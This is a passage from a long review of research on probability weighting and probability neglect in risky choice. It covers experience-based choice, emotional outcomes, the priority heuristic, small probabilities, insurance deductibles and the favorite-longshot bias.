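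Haines and colleagues simulated people who had the same weighting curve for stated odds and odds learned by sampling, but who learned at different rates from good and bad surprises. The standard analysis wrongly found different curves, and the direction of the error depended on the learning rates, the sample size and the type of problem. When they fitted their models to real choices by 104 people, learning and memory explained behavior that changes in the weighting curve did not. The conflicting curves in the literature may therefore partly reflect how people learn rather than how they weight what they have learned.

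### Choosing without probabilities

People who sample may not use probabilities at all. Wulff and colleagues describe the natural-mean heuristic, in which a person averages the payoffs they have seen from each option and picks the option with the higher average. Someone who draws 4, 4, 0, 4 and 4 from one button and only 3s from the other compares 3.2 with 3 and chooses the first. This person responds to how often the zero appears without estimating or weighting its probability.

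The rule fits many choices. People who had seen every possible outcome chose the option with the higher average in a median of 66% of choices, compared with 89% when they had missed an outcome. When the odds were stated, people chose the option with the higher expected value in 55% of choices. Part of this difference arises because small samples exaggerate the contrast between options, which makes choices easier. When the samples matched the true odds, the gap was smaller, with 69% for sampled choices and 63% for described ones.

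Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, since about a third of choices broke the rule even when people had seen every outcome. Experience and description can also lead to different choices when no rare events are involved. Hertwig and Pleskac cite a 2011 study by Elliot Ludvig and Marcia Spetch, in which people chose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Extreme outcomes had more influence on people who had experienced them than on people who had read about them. Averaging gives both outcomes equal weight, and a weighting curve does not obviously explain why a 50% chance should count differently once people have experienced it.

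## When the odds are stated, do people use them?

People who learn about options by sampling can choose without thinking about probability. People who read the odds could ignore them too, and a fitted weighting curve would not necessarily reveal it. Suppose one lottery has a 15% chance of losing $20, and another has a 10% chance of losing $25. The $25 lottery has the smaller expected loss, $2.50 against $3.00, and the 1992 formulas also narrowly favor it. Someone who looks only at the dollar amounts will choose the $20 lottery.

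Cumulative prospect theory can also reproduce that choice. If sensitivity is zero, every probability between 0 and 1 has the same weight, so the smaller loss always looks better. A researcher who fits the theory to this person's choices will find a nearly flat curve. That looks like extremely uneven weighting, even though the person never used the odds.

Psychologists have studied whether people weight stated probabilities or ignore them by testing a rival model that leaves probabilities out, and by recording what people look at before they choose. They have often used outcomes that arouse strong feelings.

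### Kisses and electric shocks

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that the bend in the weighting function comes partly from emotion. Even a small chance of something thrilling or frightening arouses hope or fear, and a larger chance may not arouse much more. They predicted that the function would bend more for emotional outcomes than for amounts of money of similar value.

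In one experiment, people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite film star. 70% took the money when both were certain, but 65% preferred the kiss when each had a 1% chance. If most people value the kiss less than $50, cumulative prospect theory can explain this reversal only if a 1% chance of a kiss gets more weight than a 1% chance of money.

In another experiment, people said how much they would pay to avoid a risk. The median payment to avoid losing $20 was $1 when the chance was 1%, and $18 when it was 99%. To avoid a painful electric shock, the median payments were $7 and $10, an increase of less than half for a risk 99 times as large. This is close to probability neglect in the strict sense, but it is unclear from the payments whether people weighted the 1% chance heavily or paid to avoid a possible shock regardless of the odds.

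Physical reactions can be just as unresponsive to the odds. *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) cites a 1975 experiment in which people's heart rates before an electric shock did not depend on whether the chance of the shock was 50% or 100%.

In 2010, Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov suggested an explanation that relies less on emotion. Money comes as a number, which people can easily combine with a probability, whereas a kiss or a shock does not. People may therefore use the odds less for kisses and shocks because the calculation is harder, not because their feelings are stronger.

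### Side effects and matched sums of money

Rottenstreich and Hsee matched each emotional outcome with the median price that people in a pilot study put on it, which could be wrong for any particular person. In 2014, Pachur and colleagues used each participant's own price instead. Forty students at the University of Basel imagined that they needed a drug and stated how much extra they would pay for a version without a given side effect, such as fever or memory loss.

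The students then made 13 choices between drugs and 13 matching choices between losses of money. For example, someone who would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia might choose between a drug with a 15% chance of causing fever and one with a 10% chance of causing insomnia. The matching choice was between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25. All the choices were hypothetical.

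People reversed their choices 46% of the time on average, though they would have made the same choice both times if only the odds and the stated values mattered. They chose the option with the better expected value in 61% of the money problems but only 49% of the drug problems.

Pachur and colleagues then tested which of two rules better described each person's choices. One rule multiplies each loss by its probability and picks the option with the better expected value. The other, called minimax, ignores the odds and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. They repeated the study with 96 students, and ran a version with 80 students in which the outcomes were pleasant hotel extras, such as a sea view. In that version they replaced minimax with maximax, which picks the option with the best possible outcome.

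Three later studies used similar methods to study choices where the outcomes were side effects. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, compared minimax with cumulative prospect theory instead of expected value. Pachur, Suter and Hertwig (2017), in *How the twain can meet*, compared it with expected value again. Philips, Pachur and colleagues, in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?*, identified the worst outcome from people's ratings of how upset each one would make them. The table shows the share of people whose choices best fitted a rule that ignores probability.

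| Study | Money problems | Matched problems |
|---|---|---|
| Pachur and colleagues 2014, side effects (40 people) | 5% | 45% |
| Pachur and colleagues 2014, hotel extras (80 people) | 4% | 39% |
| Pachur and colleagues 2014, side effects (96 people) | 21% | 76% |
| Suter and colleagues, side effects alone (42 people) | 0% | 31% |
| Suter and colleagues, side effects with prices (40 people) | 3% | 23% |
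| Pachur and colleagues 2017, side effects (80 people) | 5% | 36% |
| Philips and colleagues, side effects (153 people) | 10% | 61% |

The share was always higher for the emotional outcomes, but it ranged from under a quarter to over three quarters. Some of this variation is because the studies used different numbers of problems and different rival models.

Suter and colleagues gave each person 44 problems of each kind, enough to fit separate curves for each person. Average sensitivity was 0.49 for money and 0.34 for side effects, and elevation was much higher for side effects. With the average parameters from the group that saw no prices, as the probability goes from 10% to 90%, the weight rises from 0.37 to 0.83 for a loss of money but only from 0.73 to 0.92 for a side effect.

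These curves agree with Rottenstreich and Hsee's prediction, but they do not show whether people weighted the odds or ignored them. Among people who saw no prices, prospect theory best described the choices of 95% when the outcomes were money. When the outcomes were side effects, it best described 29%, and minimax, which ignores the odds, best described 31%. Neither model described the other 40% better than random choice, so many people neither followed prospect theory nor consistently ignored the odds.

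The large unclassified group is a problem for the comparison. Pachur and colleagues argued in 2014 that if people's prices were unreliable, or if emotion made their choices erratic, more people should be unclassifiable in the drug problems than in the money problems. That did not happen in their own studies, but it did in Suter and colleagues' study, where only 5% of people were unclassified in the money problems. However, in an earlier study, Pachur and Mirta Galesic asked people for their prices twice and found no sign that unreliable prices caused the difference between drugs and money.

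The study gives evidence against the idea that side effects are harder to use in calculations. Half the participants saw their own price next to each side effect, for instance "fever (15 francs)", but this made little difference. They still chose as if they were less sensitive to the odds of side effects than to the odds of losing money.

Within the money problems, sensitivity was also lower for more upsetting losses (0.23) than for less upsetting ones (0.42). But the more upsetting losses were much larger, with a median of 200 francs compared with 15, so we cannot separate the effect of feeling from the effect of size.

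Another possibility is that strong feelings use up the mental effort people need to weigh the odds. If so, hurrying people should widen the difference between their choices about drugs and money. Philips and colleagues told about half their participants to decide as fast as they could. These people took a median of 3.0 seconds per choice, compared with 4.8 for the others, but the share who ignored probability in the drug problems was about 61% in both groups. The time pressure was fairly mild, since people could still set their own pace and did not report significantly more stress. Philips and colleagues suggest that people may instead be trying to avoid regret, though their experiment did not test this.

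### Looking at the odds and using them

In the 96-person study, Pachur and colleagues also recorded what people looked at. They used Mouselab, a program that hides each outcome and probability behind a box until the person clicks on it. When the outcomes were amounts of money, people opened outcomes and probabilities about equally often, 5.6 and 5.5 times per choice. When the outcomes were side effects, they opened outcomes 4.5 times and probabilities 4.0 times.

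People therefore looked at the odds less often when choosing between drugs, as neglect would predict. But nearly half of their clicks were still on probabilities, even though minimax best described 76% of people. People classified as following minimax still opened probabilities 4.4 times per choice, compared with 5.2 for those classified as following expected value.

Someone who followed minimax exactly would have no reason to open those boxes. Perhaps people read the odds but ignored them, or used them in too few choices for the classification to show it. A rule that ignores probability can describe people's choices well even when they have read the probabilities.

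### Changing the story but not the sums

Content can also affect people's weights when every outcome has a price in money. In *Exaggerated Risk*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2009) had 60 students at the University of Warwick choose between sure amounts and risks. One group might choose between a 1% chance of losing £400 and a sure loss of £20. Another group saw the same figures as a 1% chance of losing luggage worth £400 or a £20 insurance premium. Two other groups had the chance to gain money, described as either a gamble or an insurance rebate.

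In the gamble with losses, the share of risk-averse choices fell from 90% to 17% as the probability of the loss rose, consistent with the fourfold pattern. In the insurance version, it fell only from 100% to 60%. The descriptions did not significantly affect choices about gains.

Across five experiments, Kusev and colleagues found that people overweighted small, medium and moderately large probabilities when making decisions about precautions. People who overweight most probabilities may still respond when the probability changes, so overweighting differs from neglect. The same odds and sums also produced different curves, which counts against treating the curve as a general taste for risk.

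Kusev and colleagues attribute the effect to memory. They found that the weights depended on how easily people could bring the event to mind, and they suggest that personal experience affects decisions even when the odds are stated. If so, part of the effect may arise because people don't believe the stated odds. Someone who has often lost luggage may doubt that the risk is really 1%, and would then be overestimating the chance rather than overweighting it.

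Losing luggage can also be worse than losing its stated value in money, because the owner has to replace it and may have been fond of some of the contents. This extra loss would make insurance more attractive at every probability. A researcher who counted only the £400 would mistake the added appeal for a higher weighting curve.

### The priority heuristic

Minimax describes few people's choices about money, because most people do respond to the odds. In 2006 Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed a rule that uses probabilities without multiplying them by anything. For two lotteries that offer gains, the priority heuristic works as follows:

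1. Compare the smallest gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the lottery whose smallest gain is higher.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of those smallest gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the lottery whose smallest gain is less likely.
3. Otherwise, choose the lottery with the largest possible gain.

For losses, people compare the smallest losses, their probabilities and then the largest losses, and choose the more attractive option at each step.

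A person needs all three steps to choose between Allais's 11% chance of $1 million and 10% chance of $5 million. The smallest gain is zero in both lotteries, so the person compares the chances of winning nothing, which are 89% and 90%. These differ by only one percentage point, so the person compares the largest gains and takes the chance of $5 million.

Allais's other choice was between a sure $1 million and a lottery that offers up to $5 million but carries a 1% chance of nothing. The smallest gains, $1 million and zero, differ by more than a tenth of $5 million, so under the rule the person takes the sure million without considering the odds. The rule correctly predicts both of Allais's choices without a weighting function, whereas the 1992 formulas predict the wrong choice when the sure million is offered.

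The rule can also lead to absurd choices. A person following it would take $10 for sure over a 99% chance of $100, because the smallest gains ($10 and $0) differ by exactly a tenth of $100. Brandstätter and colleagues proposed the rule for difficult choices, where the expected values are close, so it isn't meant to cover this example. But people would then need a way to recognize easy choices, and comparing expected values would require the multiplication that the rule is meant to avoid.

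In the original tests, the priority heuristic predicted the majority's choices better than prospect theory did. But a rule that fits majorities may not describe individuals. In 2012 Andreas Glöckner and Thorsten Pachur compared prospect theory with the priority heuristic and 12 other simple rules, and prospect theory predicted individuals' choices best. Pachur and colleagues concluded in 2017 that no existing heuristic can explain risky choices across a wide range of problems.

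### What people look at

The priority heuristic also predicts how people search for information. They should first compare the smallest gain in one lottery with the smallest gain in the other, and look at the probabilities of those gains only if that comparison does not settle the choice. Someone who multiplies each outcome by its probability should instead go back and forth between outcomes and probabilities within one lottery before turning to the other.

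Studies that tracked what people looked at have given mixed results. Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen found in 2008 that people moved between outcomes and probabilities more often than the heuristic predicts. In a 2011 eye-tracking study, Glöckner and Ann-Katrin Herbold found evidence that people combine outcomes and probabilities. But in a 2013 eye-tracking study, Yin Su and colleagues found that people mostly compared one lottery with the other, as heuristics predict, and looked at only some of the information.

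In *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (2013), Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues examined the order in which people looked up information separately from how often they looked it up. The order fitted the priority heuristic better than a model in which people multiply and add, but neither model predicted how often people looked at each piece of information. People seemed to rely more on the heuristic in difficult problems and to make more trade-offs in easy ones.

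These records are hard to interpret because people can look at a number without using it. Someone may look from an outcome to its probability only because the two are side by side on the screen. A long look can mean that a number matters or that it is hard to understand. Still, most of the records are evidence against the simplest form of neglect in choices about money, since they show people looking at the stated odds.

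### The curves that simple rules leave behind

In 2017, Pachur and colleagues used computer simulations to study what a fitted weighting curve would look like if people used simple rules. They applied five rules to 180 pairs of two-outcome lotteries, then fitted cumulative prospect theory to the resulting choices. Three of the rules were minimax, maximax and the priority heuristic. The other two were the least-likely rule, which picks the lottery whose worst outcome is less probable, and the most-likely rule, which compares only the most probable outcome of each lottery.

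| Rule | Uses probabilities | Fitted sensitivity | Choices the theory reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | Never | 0.11 | 91% |
| Maximax | Never | 0.10 | 95% |
| Priority heuristic | Sometimes | 0.17 | 73% |
| Least-likely | Always | 0.90 | 63% |
| Most-likely | Always | 0.96 | 59% |

The fitted sensitivity correctly showed how much each rule used the odds. But prospect theory reproduced choices most accurately for the two rules that never use the odds, so a close fit cannot be evidence that people weight probabilities.

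Simple rules also affect the curve's elevation. For minimax, the fitted curve gives a 10% chance of a gain a weight of about 0.03 and a 90% chance a weight of about 0.05. For losses, the weights are about 0.79 and 0.86. Both curves are nearly flat, but the curve is very low for gains and high for losses because minimax depends only on the worst outcome. For maximax, the curve is high for gains and low for losses.

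The high, flat curves that Suter and colleagues found for side effects resemble the one that minimax produces for losses. Most curves measured with money look different. Imai and colleagues' average curve is much steeper than the one for minimax or maximax, and neither especially high nor low. However, the data behind an average like this could still include a few people who follow minimax and others who follow maximax, since their elevations would partly cancel out.

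In simulations of the priority heuristic, Pachur and colleagues kept the rule the same but changed the problems, so that its first step, which compares only the smallest gains or losses, settled the choice more or less often. The fitted sensitivity was 0.30 when that step settled 75% of choices, 0.49 when it settled half, and 0.94 when it settled a quarter. If people choose this way, their measured sensitivity depends heavily on which problems the researcher gives them, and it will not carry over to other decisions as a stable taste would.

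Researchers can still tell simple rules from prospect theory if they have enough choices. When Pachur and colleagues compared the models directly on simulated choices, they identified the correct one every time, even after reversing a third of the choices at random. But this works only if the candidates include the rule a person follows, which is uncertain with real people.

In their experiment with side effects, people classified as following minimax in the drug problems had an average sensitivity of 0.21, close to what the simulations would suggest. Those classified as following expected value averaged 0.46, still far below 1, the value for someone who takes probabilities at face value. The classification shows only that expected value described these people better than minimax or guessing did.

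### Attention and the shape of the curve

The weighting curve may also reflect how people divide their attention, even if they don't follow a fixed rule. *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention* reported a link between attention and the curve, but the link is modest. Pachur (2019), in *Predicting preference from attention*, gives correlations of 0.22, 0.24 and 0.35 between measures of attention and the theory's parameters. Even at 0.35, attention accounts for only about 12% of the differences between people in that parameter.

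Looking more at one option than the other can also affect the curve. Zilker and Pachur simulated choices between safe and risky options in *Nonlinear Probability Weighting Can Reflect Attentional Biases in Sequential Sampling*. In their model, a preference builds up as a person looks back and forth, and the option the person is looking at has more influence at that moment. Looking longer at the safe option therefore makes the person more likely to choose it. When they fitted prospect theory to such choices, the effects of attention could appear as nonlinear probability weighting.

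If this happens with real people, they may take in every probability correctly but spend more time looking at the sure sum, so a bent curve does not have to mean that they neglect or distort the odds. The simulations show that this is possible but don't measure how often it happens. *The multiple attentional roots of probability weighting in risky choice* notes that the link with attention to options and the link with attention to probabilities come from separate analyses, which used different measures of attention.

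### The chance of losing anything

People may also consider the overall chance of losing money, a use of probabilities that cumulative prospect theory does not describe. Zeisberger (2022) tested this in *Do people care about loss probabilities?* with pairs of lotteries such as the following, in which each outcome has a 25% chance.

| | Outcomes in euros | Chance of a loss | Expected value | Value from the 1992 formulas |
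|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery LOW | −45, +0.50, +1, +52 | 25% | 2.13 | −9.20 |
| Lottery HIGH | −40, −1, −0.50, +56 | 75% | 3.63 | −7.50 |

Expected value and cumulative prospect theory both favor HIGH. Its smallest loss is less than a euro, and in the theory a loss of 50 cents is only slightly worse than a gain of 50 cents. But three of its four outcomes are losses. Zeisberger found that people tended to prefer lotteries with a lower chance of losing, even when other measures favored the alternative. They also put more money into such lotteries when they could divide a sum between options or decide how much to invest. This happened whether people knew the odds in advance or had to learn them from results.

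A formula that Enrico Diecidue and Jeroen van de Ven proposed in 2008 can account for this:

V = Σ pᵢ × v(xᵢ) + a × P(gain) − b × P(loss)

The first term is ordinary expected utility, which uses the stated probabilities unchanged. The other terms add a bonus for the total chance of a gain and subtract a penalty for the total chance of a loss. Changing an outcome from +0.50 to −0.50 barely affects the first term. But if that outcome has a 25% chance, the change also lowers the lottery's value by 0.25 × (a + b).

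The same formula describes someone who uses a value function with a sudden drop at zero, because any loss, however small, then reduces value by an extra amount. Zeisberger recommends such a value function. The result may therefore reflect how people value small losses more than how they treat probability. Participants could also have counted the minus signs without thinking about probabilities, since the four outcomes were equally likely.

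The results also depend on the task. Zeisberger notes that a 2015 study by Diecidue and colleagues found no aversion to the probability of losing when it measured certainty equivalents instead of asking people to choose between lotteries. Haim Levy and Moshe Levy, however, did find this aversion with real stakes of up to $1,500, and among fund managers and financial analysts.

A 2026 study by Lisa Posey, Anthony Kwasnica and Charles Geier examined how people's choices change when a loss becomes impossible. Wagner (2026), in *People avoid loss, regret rather than rely on 'risk-return' financial strategy*, reports that they gave 228 people $17 each and had them make a series of choices between two gambles. Every gamble had a 75% chance of its higher outcome and a 25% chance of its lower one. In one example, a fixed gamble pays $7 or loses $7. The alternative starts by paying nothing or losing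 $7, and both outcomes improve by $1 each round.

People were 10 percentage points more likely to avoid the alternative when it could lose money than when it could not. The difference was 15 points for women and 8 for men. Many people switched to the alternative as soon as it could no longer lose money, although this was not the most profitable time to switch.

In the example, the alternative has the higher expected value once it pays $6 or loses $1, so waiting another round costs money. But when it pays $7 or nothing, it is also at least as good as the fixed gamble whichever outcome occurs, which is a good reason to choose it even for someone with no special dislike of losing. Because the odds were always 75% and 25%, the study shows how people respond to the possibility of a loss but doesn't test whether that response changes with the loss's likelihood.

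Posey and colleagues also varied whether participants would learn the result of the gamble they had turned down. Women were 6 percentage points more likely to avoid a gamble they might regret, while the feedback did not appear to affect men. The odds and payoffs were the same in both cases, so no weighting curve can explain why the women's choices changed.

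## Are very small probabilities overweighted or ignored?

The weighting formulas give similar weights to a 10% chance but very different weights to a chance of 1 in 10,000. In the table, the 1992 formula has its usual exponent for gains, 0.61. The other two have an elevation of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.68, the average that Imai and colleagues found.

| Stated probability | 1992 formula | Log-odds formula | Prelec's formula |
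|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.055 | 0.042 | 0.059 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.024 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0036 | 0.0019 | 0.0108 |

The largest weight for a 1-in-10,000 chance is almost six times the smallest, and even the smallest is 19 times the stated probability. As p approaches zero, the ratio w(p)/p grows without limit, so the curves are infinitely steep at zero, as they are at certainty. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010), in *Probability Weighting Functions*, point out that all the standard formulas have this property. Prelec saw it as an advantage because it captures the difference in kind between an impossible event and an improbable one. Kahneman and Tversky's example was Russian roulette. People would pay far more to remove the only bullet than to go from four bullets to three, though either change lowers the chance of dying by the same one in six.

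But the steepness can lead to absurd predictions. Suppose a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. With each toss, the prize doubles and its probability halves. Under the 1992 formulas, however, the prize's value grows by a factor of 1.84, while its weight eventually shrinks by a factor of only about 1.53. The sum of the weighted values therefore grows without limit, and the theory predicts that a person would pay any price to play. Pavlo Blavatskyy raised this problem in 2005.

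The 1979 version of the theory left the curve undefined near both ends. Kahneman and Tversky thought people simplify a prospect before evaluating it, and may discard a very unlikely outcome or treat a very likely one as certain. They wrote that "highly unlikely events are either ignored or overweighted". That allows for almost any behavior, because it doesn't specify who will do which, or when.

People can also respond to the presence of a risk more than to its size, as they did with electric shocks.

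### One dangerous option or two

Laboratory studies of rare events seldom use probabilities below 5%. Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, tested probabilities as low as 1 in 10,000. They gave 519 Americans between 3,000 and 7,000 points each, worth 10 cents per thousand, and offered them two options. For about half the participants, only one option was dangerous. It offered a larger gain but carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing every point, while the safe option offered an even chance of winning 5 points. For the others, both options were dangerous. The safer one carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing everything, and the one with the larger gain carried a 15-in-10,000 chance. The 1992 formula for losses gives the larger risk more than six times the weight of the smaller one.

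When only one option was dangerous, about 56% of people avoided it, judging from the published test statistic. When both were dangerous, about 69% chose the more dangerous one. Perfors and Van Dam conclude that people noticed whether a risk was present but mostly not how large it was. If they could lose everything either way, they compared the gains.

The priority heuristic predicts the same choices. If only one option can wipe out a person's points, its worst outcome is far worse than the other's, so the person picks the other option. If both can, the worst outcomes are the same and their probabilities differ by much less than 10 percentage points, so the person picks the option with the larger gain.

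On average, the riskier option earned more points for people who had fewer than 5,000, and the safer option earned more for people above that. But choices hardly varied with the number of points people had. In a second experiment, with 485 people, the chances of losing everything were about ten times as high, which made the safer option much better for everyone. People still leaned toward the safe option when only one option could lose them everything, and toward the riskier option when both could.

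Participants also chose a plan for 2,000 plays in a row. Over that many plays, a 1-in-10,000 event has an 18% chance of happening at least once, and an event 15 times as likely has a 95% chance. Most people picked one option for all 2,000 plays. When both options were dangerous, a slight majority of these people still picked the riskier one in the first experiment, but they split about evenly in the second. Perfors and Van Dam take the even split as a sign that people had registered the difference in risk to some extent.

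Participants could lose at most 70 cents, so the results may not apply to real catastrophes. The options also described the loss as losing "everything", which may have drawn attention away from the numbers.

### Turning down a free chance

Many people refuse a small chance of winning even when it is free, although people who overweight small chances should accept it. *Opportunity Neglect* (Prinsloo, Barasz and colleagues, 2022) reports this finding from seven preregistered studies with 2,890 adults, in the field, in the laboratory and online. In one study, some people could take a 1% chance of winning $99 and others a 99% chance of winning $1, both with an expected value of 99 cents. According to Young (2022), in *People avoid unlikely opportunities, even when taking the chance costs nothing*, 40% turned down the 1% chance, compared with 1.4% who turned down the 99% chance.

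The fourfold pattern predicts the opposite, since it includes risk seeking for unlikely gains. Under the 1992 formulas, the 1% chance of $99 is worth about $3.70 and the 99% chance of $1 is worth about 90 cents, so the 1% chance should be more attractive.

Underweighting cannot fully explain the refusals either. Someone who treats a 1% chance as zero has no reason to accept the offer or to refuse it. Yet in another study, where "yes" was preselected, 22% of those with a 1% chance of winning $1 switched to "no", compared with 1% when the chance was 99%. Those who switched must have seen some drawback in accepting. They may have wanted to avoid disappointment or suspected a catch, although comprehension checks showed that most participants knew they could not lose money.

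Fewer people refused when the researchers pointed out that refusing meant choosing a 0% chance of winning. This supports their view that people tend to treat 1% as practically nothing. But 60% of people accepted the chance of $99, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much they valued it, so some of them may have overweighted it. In an earlier conference version of the paper, which covers 3,189 people, the share who showed opportunity neglect ranged from 18.0% to 56.4% across studies.

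### Bids for insurance

In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss whose probability ranged from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except when the probability was 1%. At 1%, the bids split into two groups. Some people bid zero, which suggests they ignored the risk, while others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents, which suggests they overweighted it.

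The split also appeared when McClelland and colleagues raised the loss to $40, and it lasted through 50 rounds. Fifty rounds may be too few for experience to bring the two groups together. If each round is independent, a loss with a 1% risk has about a 61% chance of never occurring in that time.

*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes a similar split in an experiment with large stakes and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the odds were vague, fewer people refused to pay, and those who were willing to pay offered more. Many people refused even when they had exact probabilities, so a lack of information was not the only reason for refusing.

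Averages can hide such a split, as they can in choices based on sampling. Suppose half of a group bids nothing to insure against a 1% chance of losing $40 and the other half bids $1.60. The average bid is 80 cents, twice the expected loss of 40 cents, which looks like moderate overweighting.

In other experiments, reported in a 1978 book on disaster insurance, Howard Kunreuther and colleagues made the loss rarer and larger while keeping the expected loss the same. Below a certain probability, the share of people who bought insurance fell sharply, even when the price was below the expected loss. *Preference for insuring against probable small losses* offers two explanations for results of this kind. People may refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability is below some threshold. Or each extra dollar of loss may hurt less than the one before, so that a loss ten times as large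 feels less than ten times as bad.

Cumulative prospect theory includes the second idea, but its weighting curve has a stronger effect in the opposite direction. When a loss becomes ten times as large and a tenth as likely, the 1992 value function makes it about 7.6 times as bad, while its decision weight falls by a factor of only about 4.9 once the probability is small. Under the theory, insurance should therefore become more attractive as disasters become rarer and larger, but Kunreuther and colleagues found the reverse.

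### Insurance deductibles

Some of the best field evidence for overweighting comes from home and car insurance. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) studied 4,170 American households that chose deductibles for three kinds of coverage. They estimated each household's chance of making a claim from more than a million yearly records for cars and more than a million for homes. The average chance was 2.1% to 8.4% a year, depending on the coverage.

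A household might pay for a lower deductible because it especially dislikes large losses, or because it gives too much weight to the chance of a claim. Barseghyan and colleagues could separate these explanations because the menus offered several deductibles. A household that only gives too much weight to the chance of a claim will pay exactly twice as much to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500 as from $500 to $250, while one that also dislikes large losses will pay more than that. The table compares their estimated weights with those from the 1992 formula for losses.

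| Chance of a claim | Estimated weight | 1992 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.17 |

For a household with a 2% chance of a claim, cutting the deductible from $1,000 to $500 saves $10 a year on average. With the estimated probability weights alone, the household would pay about $42 for the lower deductible. Its dislike of large losses raises this to $57.

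The two sets of weights are close, but the estimated curve is flatter. It also seems to approach a positive weight as the probability approaches zero. In this respect it is closer to the 1979 curve than to the later formulas. But there were few data on claim probabilities below 1%, so the curve could still drop sharply in the range where people might ignore a risk.

The sample also included only households that had bought both kinds of policy, so it would leave out anyone who ignored such risks and went without insurance. *Regulating Consumer Demand in Insurance Markets (2010)* reports that people often choose deductibles that are too low, and that most show either very little interest in catastrophe insurance or far too much.

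The households may also have overestimated their chance of a claim. Their policies did not state the probability, and Barseghyan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish mistaken beliefs from probability weighting. They tested two other explanations, in which a claim hurts more because it is worse than the household expected or because it is disappointing. Neither explanation alone could produce the estimated curve.

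### Bets on long shots

Racetrack betting also seems to show overweighting. In many betting markets, winners share the money staked, minus the track's cut, so the bettors determine the odds. Bets on longshots lose more on average than bets on favorites, which means bettors put too much on horses that are unlikely to win. Economists call this the favorite-longshot bias.

If a bettor values money in proportion to its amount and finds a horse at odds of R to 1 just worth backing, the bettor's weight on its winning is 1 / (R + 1). For a horse at 99 to 1, that weight is 0.01. If such horses won only one race in 200, the weight would be twice their actual probability of winning. But people who enjoy risk, and who value each extra dollar of winnings more than the last, would make the same bets even if they weighted probabilities accurately.

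Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, compared these explanations using more complicated bets, such as the exacta, in which the bettor must pick the first two horses in order. In the risk-loving model, bettors care about the overall chance of winning, whereas in the distorted-probability model they misjudge the chance at each of the two steps. Snowberg and Wolfers fitted both models to ordinary bets from a decade of North American races, then used them to predict exacta payouts. The distorted-probability model predicted them better.

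*Estimating Risk Preferences in the Field* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2018) describes less favorable results from more than 34,000 British races. When Bruno Jullien and Bernard Salanié fitted Prelec's curve to the odds in 2000, it was close to the diagonal, meaning there was little distortion. Using their version of cumulative prospect theory, they found strong distortion only in the weights for losing. These weights overstated a favorite's moderate chance of losing, but an outsider's chance of losing was already near 100%, so they could not overstate it much. Long shots can therefore seem relatively attractive even if people do not overweight the chance of winning.

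Differences of opinion could also produce the bias without any probability weighting. Bettors can overrate a hopeless horse by much more than they can underrate it, and those who overrate it are the ones who back it. In 2015, Amit Gandhi and Ricardo Serrano-Padial fitted a model of this kind to more than 176,000 races. They estimated that about 70% of bettors had roughly correct beliefs, while the beliefs of the other 30% varied widely. Beliefs varied less in races where the horses had won before, which gave bettors more information. The model also fitted the data better than Jullien and Salanié's approach, which assumes that everyone bets alike.

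The "misperceptions" that Snowberg and Wolfers found could thus be false beliefs, unequal weighting of accurate beliefs, or both. Racegoers also don't represent people in general, because people who ignore long shots have less reason to go to the track.

### Uninsured homes and red lights

Many people in places prone to floods or earthquakes do not insure against them. Kunreuther and colleagues suggested in 1978 that most such homeowners had not considered how they would recover from a disaster, because they regarded the chance as low enough to ignore. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami add that only 10% to 20% of American motorists wore seat belts voluntarily before states began requiring them in the mid-1980s, and that drivers use mobile phones and run red lights although an accident could kill them.

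The economist Avner Bar-Ilan calculated in 2000, from Israeli data, that running a red light saves at most about a minute. A driver who wants only to minimize average time lost should therefore stop if a slight injury would mean losing at least 0.9 days, a serious injury 13.9 days, or death 69.4 days. These figures imply that running a light carries a risk of about 1 in 1,300 of slight injury, 1 in 20,000 of serious injury and 1 in 100,000 of death. Drivers who overweighted that risk of death would be especially careful to stop. Since death is far worse than losing 69 days, those who run red lights apparently give the risk too little weight.

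But the driver may not believe that the risk is so high. Many people are overconfident about their driving, and most have run so few red lights that they are unlikely to have had an accident doing it. Hearing about other people's experience may not help. Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015), in *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, found that regular summaries of outcomes made people take a 1-in-200 risk more often, even when the odds were displayed. Some drivers also fail to notice the light, or run it out of habit without considering an accident.

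Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, propose that homeowners would use the probability of a disaster sensibly if they knew it, but finding it out takes time and effort. If the likely benefit seems too small, they never look into insurance, so we can't infer from their choices how they would weight the odds. This may explain many uninsured homes, but not why people in experiments pay nothing for insurance when they already have the exact odds.

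Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, blame biased perceptions of risk and consider the simple remedy of stating the risk over a longer period. A 1% yearly chance of a flood becomes a 26% chance over 30 years. If people ignore probabilities below a threshold, the larger figure may exceed it. However, Chaudhry and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effect lasts.

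### A curve with a threshold

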